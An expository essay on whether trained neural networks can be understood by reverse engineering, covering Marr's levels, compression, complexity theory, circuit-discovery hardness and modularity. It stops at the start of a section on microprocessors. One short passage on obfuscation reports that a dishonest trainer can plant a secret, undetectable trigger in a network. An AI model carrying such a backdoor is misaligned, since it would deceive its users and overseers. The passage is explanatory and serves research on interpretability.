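# Can an Intelligent System Be Understood by Its Creators? Reverse Engineering of Chips, Brains and Neural Networks

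## What it means to understand a machine you have built

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished system works without its design documents. Engineers do this to a competitor's engine, or to old software whose source code has been lost. Biologists do something similar with cells and brains, which never had design documents. Over the past decade or so, AI researchers have begun doing it to machines they built themselves.

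These machines are artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, translators and image recognisers. A network's makers can read every number in it and still be unable to explain how it reaches an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) wrote that nobody, including his own company, Anthropic, can say precisely why a system summarising a financial document picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake after being right many times. He called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Whether people can overcome it depends partly on the machines and partly on what counts as an explanation.

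### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic element, a unit or "neuron", takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of f turns every negative total into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. People choose this layout but not the weights, which determine what the network does with it.

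A procedure called gradient descent sets them. The makers define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. For each weight w, the training program calculates how the loss L would change if w grew slightly, then moves w a small step (of size η) in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

A simple example is a network with a single weight w that predicts y = w·x, trained on one example (x = 2, y = 6) with squared error as the loss. Starting from w = 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step of gradient descent moves w to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step moves w to 2.28. After enough steps w settles at 3, a value nobody typed in. The result is easy to interpret with one weight, but the same procedure trains networks with billions of weights, each adjusted in response to all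 the others.

Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, fitted the whole procedure for a miniature language model into one file of 200 lines of Python, and wrote that everything beyond it "is just efficiency". The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a digest of his guide, reports that the network has 4,192 weights and trains on 1,000 names, one per step, from a list of 32,000, learning to predict each next character from 27 possible symbols. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct symbol, falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The first value is equivalent to a blind guess among the 27 symbols, and the second to a probability of roughly one in eleven.

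Karpathy can explain each of his 200 lines of code, but he did not write the network's 4,192 weights, and the code does not show what any one of them contributes to a plausible-looking name. Running the file again would produce a similar network, so the file is a good account of where the weights came from, but it explains almost nothing about how the finished network works.

The division of labour is the same for full-size networks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), staff design the rules of training, and training produces a dense web of connections that "no human can easily decipher". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms inside, and in almost all cases do not. People in the field often say that networks are "grown" rather than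 built. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) opens with the phrase, and Amodei credits it to his colleague Chris Olah. A gardener chooses the species, light, water and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant. Amodei also lists snowflakes, economies and evolution as things that people understand in principle but not in detail. These examples are in slight tension with his description of this lack of understanding as "unprecedented", though none of them was engineered.

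### A machine with nothing hidden

A very small machine makes it easier to see what a full explanation involves. The half adder, a standard building block of computer chips, adds two one-bit numbers x and y. Its two outputs are sum = x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and carry = x AND y, which is 1 only when both are.

| x | y | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
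| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the carry followed by the sum is x + y written as a two-digit binary number. In the last row, that number is 10, binary for two.

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, held that explaining a device like this means answering a separate question at each of three levels: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) calls these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels.

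At the computational level the half adder adds, but its voltages alone do not establish this. If an investigator took high voltage to mean 0 and low voltage to mean 1, the same circuit would compute OR on the carry wire and signal on the sum wire whether the two inputs match, which is not addition. So even the simplest description of what a device does depends on knowing what its signals represent.

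At the algorithmic level, a half adder can use any of several procedures. One works out XOR and AND side by side. Another finds the carry first, then sets the sum to 1 if at least one input is 1 and the carry is 0. A third uses a single operation, NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) notes that the logician Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that NAND alone suffices for every logical operation. A half adder needs only five NANDs: n = x NAND y, then sum = (x NAND n) NAND (y NAND n), and carry = n NAND n. All three procedures produce the truth table above, so one cannot tell from the table which of them a given chip uses.

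The implementation level consists of transistors and voltages. The same five NANDs would work if they were built from relays or carried out by a clerk following rules on paper.

Like any complete parts list, a file of network weights answers only the last of Marr's questions, how the system is implemented. Working out what the system computes and by what algorithm is harder, as Jonas and Kording found when they applied neuroscience's methods to an early microprocessor.

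### Ways to test whether somebody understands

Marr's scheme describes what an explanation should contain, but not how to check whether a person has one. Gurushankar and Grover complain that it is too vague to measure anything by. Several practical tests do better, though each has a gap.

The obvious test of understanding is prediction. Queloz and Beckmann compare a novice driver, who knows that a red temperature gauge means "pull over", with a mechanic, who knows that the radiator cools the fluid and that a faulty thermostat can block its circulation. Only the mechanic can predict what will happen in a case that no rule covers. This test is too weak for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can predict the output perfectly by running the network. Gurushankar and Grover cite Gao and Ganguli, who pointed out that we can simulate these networks completely, yet most machine-learning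 researchers would still admit that they don't understand them. A stricter test excludes simulation. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) reports the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

The ability to repair a machine is harder to fake. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in an essay whether a biologist could fix a radio, and his standard was that understanding a thing means being able to fix it. Applied to the half adder, this test distinguishes procedures that share a truth table. In a circuit with one XOR gate and one AND gate, a single broken gate affects only one output. In the five-NAND version, if the first gate is stuck at 1, three rows of the table stay correct, but 1 + 1 gives a sum of 1 and a carry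 of 0, so both outputs are wrong. A technician who assumed the two-gate design would look for two faults instead of one.

Gurushankar and Grover make a similar point with a simplified model of the brain's reward network, in which one region sends signals to two others. If each signal is the difference between two quantities, one well-placed intervention can correct both signals, but if one signal is a ratio instead, correcting both may take two interventions.

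Replacing a part also shows some knowledge, though less than it seems to, because the designers of the replacement need to know what the part does but little about how it does it. A cochlear implant stands in for part of the ear that no longer works. Its designers had to know what signals the healthy part passes on, but not how the tissue produces them.

Redesign tests whether a person can use their understanding to make something new. Someone who knows why the half adder works can join two of them with an OR gate to make a circuit that adds three bits. This circuit can handle a carry from the previous column, so it can be repeated to build an adder for numbers of any length. Memorising the four rows of the half adder's table would not be enough to do this. Sharkey and colleagues include several of these tests in their definition of understanding a network, which is using knowledge of its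 mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as better control or better design.

Their definition sets no limit on how long the knowledge may be, though many other writers do set one, with good reason. In the sense that matters for the rest of the evidence, understanding a machine means having a description that is much shorter than the machine itself and lets a person predict, repair and redesign it.

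### Why the description has to be short

A table with four rows is easy to read. A table for adding two 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ rows, about 18 billion billion, but the rule "add each column and carry the one" still fits in one sentence. Someone with only the table could predict every output without knowing that the machine was adding.

Queloz and Beckmann put this idea in terms of description lengths. Write L(D) for the number of bits needed to record some data as they stand, L(M) for the bits needed to state a model, and L(D|M) for the bits needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data when

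L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

One example is a message that reports rain or no rain every hour, using 24 symbols a day. Once the sender knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain, it can send only the starting hour and any exceptions. Prediction and compression go together because whatever the model predicts correctly doesn't need to be recorded separately.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin declared that comprehension *is* compression, and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has defended a version of that view. Queloz and Beckmann disagree. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but that would not have advanced astronomy. The standard objection about zip files is similar, since a compression program shrinks a novel without understanding the plot. Queloz and Beckmann answer that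 every compression exploits some regularity, and one has to ask which. Shorthand exploits regularities in the notation, which don't help predict where Venus will be next month.

I think they are right about this, and it matters in practice. An engineer can shrink a file of network weights by rounding the numbers and learn nothing about what the network does.

A model can also be too short. Propositional logic can be written with NAND as its only operator, but "x or y" then becomes (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y), and longer statements become unwieldy. Using only NAND reduces L(M) but increases L(D|M), which is a poor trade for everyday reasoning.

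Some understanding seems impossible to put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's feel for a position. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a mental model can be tacit and still compress information, since the grandmaster can handle positions never seen before. They attribute people's preference for a few principles they can state to the social need to teach and to show others that they understand. Training a network only for predictive accuracy creates no such pressure, so they expect it to produce "opaque understanding", which predicts accurately but is too complicated to pass on.

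Gurushankar and Grover build the demand for shortness into a formal definition of reverse engineering, which they call "faithful summarization". An investigator must write a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that takes a desired change in behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that produces it. The limit rules out a stored list of every possible intervention and its effect. In one of their examples, a message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of N × N nodes. To redirect it to another node, the investigator alters the nodes on a straight path from the diagonal to the new destination. The program has to store two coordinates and one simple rule, even if the grid has a million nodes.

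This is one of several proposals. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that reverse engineers neural networks, has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

### Four different claims

People who call neural networks black boxes may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

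People who say a system is not understood may mean that nobody has explained it yet, which could change. OpenAI trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, then looked for the parts that determine whether a model closes a piece of text in Python code with a single or a double quotation mark. In one model, a handful of connections were enough. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, but failed when they removed those connections. Most of what such models compute remains unexplained, and they are far smaller than commercial models. Amodei bet in 2025 that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced systems.

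A stronger claim is that no human could explain the machine, because human memory, patience and lifespan are too limited. If somebody compressed a network of a trillion weights a thousandfold without losing anything that mattered, the description would still contain a billion numbers, and reading one per second would take almost 32 years. That would be excellent compression, but no person could use the description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which scores explanations by faithfulness and description length, lists this as an open problem because standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which people don't have.

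The claim that no finite mind, human or otherwise, could understand such a machine needs a mathematical argument. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can reverse engineer, in their sense, every system in a certain broad class, even with no limit on the length of the summary. This result falls short of the claim. The class includes systems whose parts can hold infinitely many values, which no physical chip can do, and the theorem rules out only a method that works on every member. It leaves open whether an investigator could explain any particular system, and the same paper works through several that are easy to reverse engineer.

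Finally, the system itself may have no short explanation, whoever studies it. A random string of letters has no description shorter than the string. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when the only way to learn its outcome is to simulate it, and Lawrence and colleagues report his observation that even simple laws can produce such behaviour. Some people argue that large trained networks are similar. If so, a mind with vast memory could hold the whole network and run it in its head, but would still have no shorter description to give anyone else. Failure to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers may have looked for the wrong kind of regularity.

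## What mathematics says about the limits of reverse engineering

Most of the theorems that people often quote as proof that a machine has no short description, including Gurushankar and Grover's, concern a vast class of machines. A particular machine may lie outside the class or be an unusually easy member of it, so these theorems don't necessarily give an investigator reason to stop looking for a short description.

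### The machine as its own description

John von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), which he delivered as a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948, starts from a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that a network of simple on-off neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely in a finite number of words. Conversely, any such network's behaviour can be described completely, because its wiring diagram is itself a complete description. Von Neumann asked whether the description in words or the wiring diagram would be shorter.

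One of von Neumann's examples was recognising triangles. A rule for figures with three straight sides is easy to write down. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps, and triangles that an artist only hints at with shading, and each addition makes the rule longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that two shapes are alike, which he called visual analogy. He could not say whether a full account of this ability would fill thousands or millions of volumes. The connections of the visual brain might themselves be the simplest description of it. Describing what a simple machine does takes fewer words than describing its network, but the reverse might be true of an extremely complex machine.

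He offered this as a possibility without proving it. He still wanted a new logical theory of complicated automata, and he thought engineers were unlikely to build anything much more complex than the computers of 1948 without one. He was wrong about that, because engineers now train networks with billions of weights even though nobody has such a theory.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a definition that makes the suggestion exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, even though they look random. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include an interpreter for the other language.

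Simple counting shows that strings with short descriptions are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A description more than 20 bits shorter than that has at most n − 21 bits, and the number of bit strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²¹ = 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ − 1

Each description picks out at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The shortest description of a long string drawn at random is almost certainly within a few bits of the string's own length.

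The weights of a finished network, however, are not drawn at random. Training starts from random numbers, which a short seed can regenerate, and changes them by a fixed procedure and a set of examples. The weights of Andrej Karpathy's miniature language model take up about 34 kilobytes, more than the 200 lines of code and 1,000 names that produced them. The code, names and seed are therefore a shorter but complete description of the weights, though they do not explain the finished network. For the largest models this description isn't even shorter, because the training text takes up more space than the weights.

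The counting argument also gives no way to tell which strings lack short descriptions. Suppose somebody wrote a program that computes the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above, say, a trillion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a trillion bits, and it would print a string that no program so short can print. This contradiction means that no program computes complexity in general. An investigator can refute von Neumann's possibility for a particular network by compressing the network, but can hardly ever confirm it, because there is no general method for showing that a network can't be compressed.

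### A short recipe and a long result

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from the gap between how easy a network is to define and how hard it is to understand once trained. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, yet neither Lillicrap nor Kording nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the trained version tells a cat from a dog.

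They attribute the difficulty to the tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books. The two suspect that Go has a very long list of useful rules, so that after any small number of them the rest would still hold a lot of information about how to play better. Even counting only plausible games, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ of them, and a rule that excludes half of them makes no practical difference. A system with human abilities should be harder still to compress, since people can play Go and also recognise some 30,000 kinds of object. Their example of such knowledge is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, held by children and clowns, and red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from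 any principle, so a learner has to collect them.

Go is an odd choice for this argument, because perfect play is simple by Kolmogorov's measure. A short program could play perfectly by following every possible continuation to its end, though in practice it would never finish its first move. Lillicrap and Kording need a measure that counts running time as well as length. Von Neumann asked for something like it in 1948, when he complained that formal logic treats all finite chains of reasoning as equally good, even one too long for the lifetime of the universe. With a limit on time, Lillicrap and Kording's claim about Go is plausible, but it rests on people's failure to find short rules.

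The point about balloons is stronger, but it is more about what a system stores than how it works. A librarian can explain how a library works without having read the books. Whether anyone can do the same for a trained network depends on whether its stored facts can be separated from its machinery, which the argument does not address.

Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns rather than what it has learned. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, so the rules for growing a brain and changing its connections may be compact even if the adult brain is not. Lillicrap and Kording do not rule out that someone may one day understand a trained network. But knowing the rules by which a network is built and learns is only part of understanding it. Those rules help an engineer design a better network. They are much less useful for prediction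 and repair, because they don't explain why a particular network rejected a loan application or which weights to change.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* sets out a more developed version of the same advice, a research programme called *learning mechanics*. Its goal is a mathematical theory of training that predicts coarse statistics of a network, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The theory should be accurate in the average case rather than give guarantees for the worst case.

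One early success concerns the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. With the standard settings, the best learning rate for a language model falls as the model gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at every size. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant, which lets engineers find it on a small model and use it on a large one. The calculation assumes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

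Image generators with quite different internal designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If the pictures depend mostly on the training data and little on each network's design, a description of what the networks have in common could be simpler than a description of any one of them. However, how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

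Lillicrap and Kording had rejected the comparison with gases as a guide to brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. This is a fair objection to a compact theory of what a network has learned, but learning mechanics is not meant to be one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and leaves those to mechanistic interpretability. It compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

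### What tests from outside can settle

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what can be learned about a machine without opening it. He imagined a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. Pressing a button moves it from one state to another, and a lamp shows an output that depends on the state. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, another machine would have given the same results but behaves differently in other experiments.

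Suppose the experiment took 1,000 presses. Somebody could build a second machine that contains a copy of the first and a counter, and shows the opposite lamp state at press 1,001. Both machines would give the same results in the experiment.

This changes if the experimenter knows that the machine has no more than n states, because a counter needs states of its own. A long enough experiment can then determine how the machine behaves. If two such machines behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 presses will reveal it. For a machine with ten states, two buttons and a reset switch, the experimenter can try all 2¹⁹ (524,288) sequences of 19 presses and then know how it will respond to any sequence. With 100 states, the same method takes about 8 × 10⁵⁹ sequences. Other methods are more efficient on many machines, but none is efficient on all of them. A combination lock, for example,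 gives no sign of anything unusual until somebody enters the right code.

Moore's theorem applies to a customer who can only send questions to a company's language model, but not to the company, which has every weight and can count the states. Even a completed experiment of Moore's kind reveals only behaviour, which doesn't determine the procedure that produces it, as with the half adder.

### Reading the code

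Even with access to the code, there are limits to what a general procedure can determine about a program. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program computes, such as "reverses any text it receives". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can examine the code of an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it.

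The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A, ignores its result, and then reverses whatever text the user supplies. B reverses text if A stops, and never gets that far if A runs for ever. Anyone who could always tell whether B reverses text could therefore always tell whether A stops, which is impossible.

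Rice's theorem, too, rules out only a method that works in every case, and programmers regularly prove that particular programs are correct. The theorem also depends on programs that may run for ever, whereas a neural network of fixed size, given an input of fixed size, always stops after a known number of steps. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle an investigator could answer any question about its behaviour by trying them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.

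### How hard it is to find a circuit

Much of the reverse engineering of neural networks starts with a search for a circuit, the subset of parts that produces one behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many versions of this search are in multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also serve as components of language models.

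In a basic version, the investigator has a network, one input and a number u, and wants at most u neurons that give the network's answer to that input when all the others are off. Checking a proposed set is easy, because one can simply run it. Finding one is harder, since 1,000 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, a label it shares with thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic. A fast method for any of these would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one in more than half a century, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.)

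Other versions range from easy to worse:

| What the investigator wants to know | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another? | Fast |
| Which circuit gives the right answer to one input, and which neuron can it not lose? | Fast |
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the right answer to one input? | NP-complete |
| Does some circuit of at most u neurons give the right answer to every input? | Harder still, as even checking a candidate is hard |
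| Can any k neurons from a given group fail without changing one answer? | Hard in general, fast if the group is small |

The search remains hard even for shallow networks, and even when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest.

The problem in the second row of the table is easy to solve. Suppose an investigator switches off a network's neurons one by one, in any order. The answer is right with all of them on and wrong with all of them off, so at some point switching off one neuron makes it wrong. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about 20 tests, even among a million neurons. The neurons still on just before that point form a working circuit, and the investigator knows that one of them is essential, though most of the others may be doing nothing. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit *quasi-minimal*.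 They think a widely used automatic method, which removes one component at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes, is well suited to finding these circuits. That would explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs that nobody tested.

Even the word "minimal" is ambiguous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ passes on x₂, v₂ and v₃ both pass on x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so the duplicates cancel and the output is x₂. Four reasonable standards for a minimal circuit allow four different answers:

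| Standard | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| The circuit has at least one node it cannot lose | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| It cannot lose any single node | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| It cannot lose any group of nodes | v₂, v₄ |
| No working circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The circuit with only v₁ copies x₂, while the circuit with v₂ and v₄ recovers x₂ by cancelling out x₁. The two circuits share no nodes, and both match the network on every input. The v₁ circuit ranks higher by the fourth standard because it is smaller, but its size is not evidence about what the network does, since the whole network uses the nodes in both circuits. Researchers have found this ambiguity in trained networks too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits found for a single behaviour can change markedly when the test prompts are reworded.

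Hadad and colleagues also found circuits in several vision models that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They used verification software, which proves statements about every input in the region, whereas most researchers check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network after tiny changes to the input. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten checks, but finding one from which no single component can be removed without breaking the guarantee may take around a million, and each check requires a lot of computation.

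How much the hardness results matter depends on what trained networks are like. If the usual assumption holds, every fast method fails on some networks, but those need not resemble the ones people train. For example, the best-known NP-complete problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Software routinely solves industrial examples with huge numbers of variables, because these have a structure that the worst cases lack. Adolfi and colleagues propose translating some circuit problems into this form so that the same software can be used on them.

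They doubt that trained networks are such easy cases, and say that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that existing methods return bloated or unreliable circuits. This fits their theory, but it could also happen because the methods are poor, or because single neurons are the wrong parts to look for. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that explaining minds from their physical wiring is similarly hard, even approximately and even for an investigator who faces no practical obstacles. Their result is also about the worst case, and typical cases may be easier.

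### Code that hides its workings

Some code is designed to hide information from people who read it. A login program can store the output of a one-way function applied to the password instead of the password itself. Such a function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A reader with the full program can follow what it does with any input but can't tell which input unlocks the account.

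Cryptographers have tried to do the same for whole programs, a goal they call obfuscation. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that the most ambitious form is impossible, because the code of some programs, however it is rewritten, reveals more than anyone could learn by running them. About two decades later, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that a weaker form exists if certain well-studied assumptions in cryptography hold. It scrambles programs so that, given two of equal size that compute the same function, no fast method can tell which one a scrambled copy came from. An investigator could have every instruction of the copy and still have no practical way to recover the original procedure, which is what an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level requires.

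Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2022. Under similar assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a secret trigger in certain simple kinds of network. Even with all the weights and the training data, nobody can efficiently tell such a network from one that was trained honestly.

These results show that full access to a system does not guarantee an explanation of it. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks. Obfuscation takes elaborate design, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights only to reduce the loss. The resulting networks may be tangled, but they are not deliberately obfuscated.

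### Can a mind understand itself?

A popular saying, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, holds that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The saying assumes that a mind can grasp only things simpler than itself. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann examined the similar assumption that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. This seems plausible because the builder must contain both a full description of the product and the equipment to build it.

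He showed that it is false for machines above a certain level of complexity. Let A be a machine that builds any machine from a written instruction, B a machine that copies instructions, and C a controller. C has A build whatever the instruction describes, has B copy the instruction, and puts the copy into the new machine. Let D be the three together. If D is given an instruction that describes D, it builds another D and puts a copy of the instruction into it, producing a full replica that can do the same. Because B copies the instruction, the instruction doesn't have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress.

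So a machine can contain a complete description of its own working parts. This falls well short of understanding, but it shows that self-description is not contradictory. The rest of the saying's appeal comes from treating understanding as a kind of copying. A brain has no room for a list of all its own connections, but a person can understand addition without storing every possible sum.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for certain decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that some fully accurate explanations will be impossible for any human to understand. The paper offers several arguments of varying quality.

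One is the counting argument. According to this argument, any decision, together with the model that made it, corresponds to a number, and some numbers have no shorter description, so some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model. Counting proves that such numbers exist, but not that any AI's decision is among them. Another argument is that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This assumes that understanding takes a separate mental state for each state of the machine, and the adder is again a counterexample.

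Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. He reasons that if an explanation is a proof, some decisions have no explanation. But a computation that stops is itself a proof that the program gives that output, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to how a machine reached its answer. It could matter to whether the answer is right, but only if the answer concerned a deep enough problem in arithmetic, which is rare in applications such as loan decisions.

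The arguments from human weakness are better. People can keep about seven items in mind at once, while a machine might keep a trillion. IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure the difficulty of ideas, so the fact that nobody has ever scored above 250 does not show that some concepts are out of reach. Calculus once challenged the best minds in Europe, but teenagers now learn it at school with better notation and teaching.

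Limited memory is less of an obstacle than it seems, because people can write things down and divide the work. For example, the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, fills thousands of pages by around a hundred mathematicians, and few if any of them have checked all of it. Dividing the work has risks. Mathematicians announced the proof as complete in the early 1980s, but part of it was missing, and two of them published the repair only in 2004. Still, the result fits in a table, and specialists understand each part of the proof.

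Tools extend this further, though in a more limited way. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Other programs have since checked the proof, so there is little doubt that the theorem is true. Still, many mathematicians felt they had learned that it was true without learning why. A computer can search, simulate and verify on a person's behalf, but its checking does not shorten a list of a thousand cases for someone trying to understand it.

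Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy is the weak point in his definition. His example is a lender's network that weighs 100 facts about an applicant. He says an explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, and one that includes all 100 with every weight is useless. But anybody could understand a system that simply added up points for 100 facts. The difficulty comes from interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on many others. Interactions also make division of labour fail, because specialists can each learn one part of a machine only if that part makes sense without the rest.

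### Systems that come apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, described the kind of system for which this works. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Each group behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time the others affect it only through their overall averages.

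His illustration was a building of well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Predicting how one room will affect its neighbour tomorrow requires only the room's average temperature, not the temperature of every cubicle.

Such a system has a much shorter description. Among 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts fall into 100 groups of ten, there are 4,500 pairs of parts within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups. That makes 9,450 in all, about a fiftieth as many. An investigator can also study one group at a time.

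Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why he expected this structure in nature. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and have to put down their work whenever a customer calls. The first builds each watch in a single run, and it falls apart if he stops. The second makes stable assemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those, and so on. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first has to place about 2.3 million parts for every watch he finishes, and the second fewer than 1,200. Simon argued that evolution works like the second watchmaker, because complex forms arise much faster when there are stable simpler ones to build on. He also cautioned that complex systems without this structure may exist and largely escape our understanding.

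Near-decomposability is the main reason for optimism about reverse engineering, because it reduces most of the difficulties above. A hard search over 1,000 parts becomes many small searches over ten parts each, which a team can divide up. Lillicrap and Kording name strong modularity, a similar property, among the features that could make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

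It is less clear whether trained networks have this separable structure. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it doesn't need to build stable parts first and then assemble them, and the usual loss contains no term for clean boundaries between groups of neurons. Training may still favour simple solutions, and simple solutions may come in separable pieces. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* treats it as an open question whether training minimises some precise form of complexity, and whether this would produce the neat circuits that interpretability researchers look for. Anyone with a network's weights can test a proposed division directly by cutting the connections between two groups and measuring how much the output changes.

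## Testing neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

Engineers design a microprocessor, the chip that runs a computer, as a set of separable blocks, and they know what each block does. Researchers can therefore test a reverse engineering method by applying it to the chip as if nobody understood it, then comparing the result with the ground truth, the correct explanation that the designers already have. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this with the standard methods of neuroscience. The idea goes back to Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?", which imagines biologists applying their usual methods to a broken radio.

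### A radio, a robot and a desktop computer

By 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, complained that the more facts researchers in his field collected, the less they understood. His school mathematics teacher had advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio that had about a hundred parts.

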